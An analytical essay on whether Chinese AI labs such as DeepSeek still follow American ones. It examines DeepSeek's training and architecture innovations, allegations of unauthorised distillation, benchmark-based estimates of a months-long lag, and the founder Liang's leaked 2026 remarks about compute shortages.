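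Chinese specialists were calmer than the headlines in late January, and the triumphal version of Liang's remark bore little resemblance to how they were talking. On 26 January, the day before the market fell, dozens of researchers and investors discussed DeepSeek at a closed-door meeting, a summary of which ChinaTalk translated. The participants thought that China was three to nine months behind rather than two years, but they still called it a follower and wondered what it should follow next. They even saw an advantage in following, estimating that a follower needs about a tenth of the compute because pioneers have already run the failed experiments. Liang had said that Chinese labs needed four times as much compute. The figures don't really conflict, since he was comparing how efficiently two labs train a model and the participants were comparing the compute needed to find out what to train.

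Chan questions whether there is a race to AGI. Some policymakers in Washington think about AGI as an earlier generation did about the atomic bomb, and expect whoever gets it first to upset the balance of power. Chinese founders talk about AGI constantly, but Chan found very little about it in Beijing's policies. The 2017 national AI plan mentions it once in passing, and the recent "AI+" programme, which promotes AI use across the economy, doesn't refer to it directly. When officials use the Chinese term, 通用人工智能, they usually seem to mean general-purpose AI. Liang avoided the ambiguity by saying "AGI" in English.

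Liang's remark is hard to read as China's entry in a race to AGI, because he spoke of AGI but not of beating anyone to it. In 2014, Xi compared technological competition to a short-track speed skating race, but he was talking about technology in general. To find a Chinese vow to reach AGI first, a writer has to combine the two men's statements.

Not all Chinese researchers share Liang's dislike of following. Chan reports that Yao Shunyu, whom Tencent had hired from OpenAI as its chief AI scientist, spoke at a summit on AGI at Tsinghua University in early 2026. Yao argued that once somebody has shown that a technical approach works, Chinese teams can copy it quickly and sometimes improve on it. He offered this as a reason for confidence.

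## Has Chinese AI stopped following?

At the end of the panel where Yao Shunyu spoke on 10 January 2026, the host asked how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and what China would need to go from "follower" to "leader". The host's question used "follower" to mean somebody who is behind, whereas Liang had meant somebody who copies. A lab that invents its own methods can still have weaker models than a rival with more chips, and a lab that only copies can come very close to the best.

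Chinese labs have clearly invented methods since 2024, DeepSeek above all. Their best models are still some months behind the best American ones.

### What DeepSeek invented after V2

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 but kept its training method secret, so DeepSeek had to find its own for R1. DeepSeek gave a model problems in mathematics and programming whose answers a computer can check. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program scored them. An answer's training signal is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right and scores 1, while the others score 0, the right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one.

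DeepSeek calls this group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The usual method needed a second large model to estimate how well an answer would score, and GRPO saves compute by using the group's average score instead. An experimental version of R1 learned to reason this way without first being trained on worked examples, and its score on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71%. OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, and DeepSeek worked out how to make one and published the method.

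Labs outside China have adopted DeepSeek's methods. The French company Mistral trained its first reasoning model, Magistral, with a modified version of GRPO in 2025, and its Mistral Large 3 has nearly the same architecture as DeepSeek V3. The Allen Institute for AI in Seattle built on GRPO for its Olmo 3 models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish too little about their training for outsiders to tell whether they did the same.

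DeepSeek made its next big change of architecture in V4, which it previewed in April 2026. MLA had shrunk what the model stores for each token, and V4 also merges the entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and use only the merged entries that seem relevant, while others merge many more at a time and use all the merged entries. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for a text of a million tokens, the larger V4 model needs 27% of the calculation per token and 10% of the cache that the company's previous model needed.

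Another change built on hyper-connections, a ByteDance proposal that widens the channel carrying information from one layer of a network to the next. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers. Each layer multiplies the signal by a matrix, so small enlargements compound. An increase of 10% per layer makes the signal about 300 times larger after sixty layers. DeepSeek solved this by allowing only matrices of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to one. Such a matrix can't enlarge the signal, and multiplying two of them gives another with the same properties, so adding layers can't enlarge the signal either.

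| Part of V4 | Who introduced it |
|---|---|
| Transformer (the basic design) | Google |
| Multi-token prediction (guessing several tokens ahead) | Researchers at Meta, among others |
| Muon (a way of adjusting parameters in training) | Keller Jordan and colleagues in the US; Moonshot AI in Beijing scaled it up |
| Hyper-connections | ByteDance; DeepSeek stabilised them |
| Attention over merged tokens | DeepSeek |
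| GRPO | DeepSeek |

An American lab's list would probably be just as mixed if it published one. More relevant to Liang's argument, several entries are Chinese, and DeepSeek was by then borrowing from Chinese companies as well as American ones.

In September the company replaced V4 with V4.1-Flash, which again has a new architecture. DeepSeek (2026) says that the model uses 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes, and that it beats the much larger V4-Pro on benchmarks. Franzen (2026) reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate* that early outside tests pointed to better value for money rather than a clear lead in intelligence. Most of DeepSeek's inventions likewise make a known ability cheaper.

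### The distillation accusations

American companies say that Chinese labs got part of their ability by distillation, training their own models on the outputs of American ones. Distillation is an ordinary technique. DeepSeek, for example, made V4 by training separate specialist models in fields such as mathematics and coding and then distilling them into one. The American companies object to labs distilling a competitor's model without permission and through disguised accounts.

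OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence of DeepSeek doing this. In February 2026 it told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models and had accessed those models through intermediaries that hid where the requests came from. OpenAI did not publish the underlying records.

Anthropic says four Chinese firms used about 49,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct at least 44.8 million exchanges with its model Claude, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million of them to Alibaba, 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half its traffic to it within a day, which is hard to explain innocently.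 But these are Anthropic's own counts, and nobody outside the company has verified them.

DeepSeek's share is about a third of one percent, but it could still do harm because a small number of good examples can teach a model a lot. In 2025, DeepSeek taught small models to reason with about 800,000 samples, most of them written with R1's help.

DeepSeek has answered only in part. When *Nature* published the R1 paper in September 2025, the company said that its base model was trained on web pages, some of which contained answers from OpenAI's models, and that DeepSeek had not added such text on purpose. This doesn't address the later charges about Claude.

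The distillation accusations do little to undermine the inventions. Nobody can learn from Claude's answers how to stabilise hyper-connections, and OpenAI's models did not reveal how OpenAI had trained them. Distillation could explain part of the models' performance. SCSP concedes that benchmark scores can't show which gains came from Chinese engineering and which from distillation. If the charges are true, though, they hurt Liang's case in another way, because training on a competitor's outputs is plainly free-riding, even if the company also contributes to shared knowledge in the same year.

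### How many months behind?

The most detailed measurement comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI estimated an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark task. A model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the two. On the resulting scale, 200 more points triple a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro solves half the time.

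DeepSeek's own paper put the lag in reasoning at three to six months. On its benchmarks, V4 looked about level with American models that were then two months old. CAISI's results may explain why the estimates differ.

| Benchmark | What it tests | V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 | Competition mathematics | 96% | 99% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science questions | 90% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing software | 74% | 81% |
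| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 46% | 79% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewriting programs in another language | 44% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Breaking into systems | 32% | 71% |

The gap is small on well-known tests, where both models score close to the maximum, and large on harder or less public ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they know, deliberately or not. CAISI is part of the US government, so it is hardly neutral. But it chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on one benchmark to check that it was running the model properly.

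The research group Epoch AI combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one index. By that measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. More recent scores are closer, with SCSP giving 163 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 158 for Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap equals roughly four months.

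That conversion is shaky. Epoch AI also found that in 2026 the best open-weight models from any country trailed the best closed ones by eight points and four months, although at 14 points a year, eight points would be seven months. The frontier may have sped up. The number of months also depends on the method, because scores rise in jumps as new models come out. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 points out that the result differs depending on whether one counts from the frontier model just above the trailing model, the one just below it, or a smooth line through all the frontier models.

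Percentages make the gap sound smaller. Stanford's AI Index called the gap "effectively closed" because the top American model led by 2.7% in March 2026, Business Today (2026) reported. In October the state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record. Such figures mean little unless the reader knows how much scores vary on the scale. On Epoch's index, all the progress from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 comes to only 19%. Three percent of Fable 5's score is five points, which corresponds to the same four months.

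Four to eight months is a fair range for the lag in 2026. That is shorter than the year or two people were quoting when Liang gave his interview, but it may not stay that short. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months, citing export controls, China's still-developing chips and an American crackdown on distillation.

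### What the other labs thought

At the January panel, Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in three to five years at 20%, and called that optimistic. He said the United States had ten to a hundred times as much compute, and that OpenAI and others spent much of it on next-generation research, while his own side used nearly all of its compute to serve customers. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap with the United States might not have narrowed at all, despite the excitement about Chinese open models.

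Yao thought a Chinese company was highly likely to lead, citing how fast Chinese teams copy. But he also said too few people in China were willing to explore new paradigms. Everyone rushed to work on proven methods, he said, while unproven areas such as long-term memory got far less investment. He named DeepSeek as an exception to the related habit of chasing benchmark scores. Asked which company was most likely to lead the next paradigm, he named OpenAI, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models* (2026).

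Yao sets a harder test of originality than Liang did in 2024, when a new attention design was enough. By Yao's standard, GRPO and V4's attention are better ways to do what American labs had already shown was worth doing. That seems right so far, since large language models and reasoning models both came first from the United States, and Chinese labs then found cheaper ways to build them.

Lin told a story that fits Liang's point about second-hand information. In 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him what models would look like in three years, because a chip takes that long to make. He didn't dare commit himself, and the chance passed. Models turned out to keep the same basic design. The chip designers couldn't get a roadmap even from a model builder at their own company, so access to model builders isn't enough. The model builders also have to be confident about where the field is going.

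Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) described the panel as a public warning that China had only a slim chance of catching up, which fits Lin's remarks but not Yao's. It also cited an analyst who suspected the speakers of lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's H200 chips. That suspicion is a reason to treat their bleak tone with some caution, but not to doubt the chip shortage itself.

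### Liang's account in 2026

Liang gave his own view to investors at a closed online meeting in May 2026, during DeepSeek's first outside fundraising. A transcript leaked on 23 July, according to Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). Feng (2026) noted in the South China Morning Post that DeepSeek has not confirmed it. Yicai's reporter saw minutes with matching figures. Zhang quoted them in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* and also noted the lack of confirmation from DeepSeek.

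Speech-recognition software evidently produced the transcript, which is full of errors. At one point an investor asks about catching up with "Office" and "MIS". Momentum Works (2026), which translated part of the transcript, explains "MIS" as DeepSeek's own training software, but a company can't catch up with its own software. The investor almost certainly said Opus and Mythos, two Anthropic models. That reading makes sense of Liang's reply that matching Opus is a fairly certain goal but matching Mythos is not. Because of errors like these, the transcript's general line of argument is more reliable than any single word or number in it.

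Liang says China has almost no disadvantage in talent, since the people come from the same pool and who goes abroad is more or less chance. In his view, the gap is in resources, and it causes every other difference, including those in models and applications. Even where Chinese researchers are weaker, he argues, it is because a shortage of chips limits how many experiments they can run.

DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series chips, most of them newly delivered. Liang estimated that the largest American models use about 800 billion parameters for each token, compared with tens of billions in China. Training a model that large would take about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips or 200,000 of Huawei's newest, not counting the chips needed for research. DeepSeek was raising 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion), but Liang said even all of that would not be enough. Other evidence supports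 him on the hardware. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), written after a visit to Shanghai's AI conference in July, described Huawei's chips as roughly two generations behind. It also said that China's most advanced training still relied largely on foreign chips that labs reach through partners abroad.

Liang's estimates of the lag are inconsistent. Within a few sentences he says 12 months, then 12 to 18, then six to 12, then two years, before settling on the account that DeepSeek is one to two years behind but uses a twentieth of the compute. Elsewhere in the meeting he says Chinese models might be able to replace foreign ones before the end of the year. Zhang reports only the estimate of 12 to 18 months. Every estimate but the shortest is longer than the lag CAISI or Epoch measured, perhaps because Liang was thinking of models that American labs had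 not released.

Efficiency surely explains part of the one-twentieth figure, but arriving late also saves compute, by a factor of ten on the estimate from the closed-door meeting of January 2025. A good follower could also get there later and much more cheaply, so the figure alone doesn't show that Chinese AI has stopped following.

Liang wanted to cut the lag to six or even three months, with compute equal to more than a twentieth of America's. He called overtaking across the board unrealistic as long as total compute differed by an order of magnitude, but thought it might be possible in a few chosen areas.

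### Did he change his mind?

In 2024 Liang dismissed talk of a gap measured in years and said the real gap was between originality and imitation. Two years later he appeared to reverse himself, measuring the gap in months and attributing it to compute.

Liang had already complained about chips in the same 2024 interview, where he estimated that Chinese labs needed four times the compute. The shortage, still a problem in 2026, may help to explain the imitation of 2024 rather than being a rival explanation. If research needs more compute than replication, as he said in 2023, a country short of chips will tend to copy. Lin described this when he said that customers used up compute that might have gone into research.

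But Liang did change part of his diagnosis. In 2024 he blamed poor organisation and a lack of confidence, and thought China had enough money. In 2026 he said China invested too little capital compared with the United States, and he no longer listed confidence among the causes. DeepSeek's own record may explain the change. Its researchers had stopped copying and others were copying them, but they were still behind, so he saw a lack of chips as the problem. Yao, looking at the whole industry, still saw too few people willing to take risks. Liang was also speaking to people whose money he meant to spend on chips, which gave him a reason not to dwell on shortages that money can't fix.

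The transcript also contains a reason to doubt that compute explains everything. Liang expected the next big advance to be continual learning, a model's ability to go on learning from experience as a new employee does. He said nobody had found a method that really worked. He told the investors that looking for one took very few chips because it mainly needed ideas, and DeepSeek called the search a "lucky dip" that anyone could join. Scaling up a discovery would still take compute that China lacks. But if the search takes so few chips, a chip shortage can't be what keeps a Chinese lab from finding the method first.
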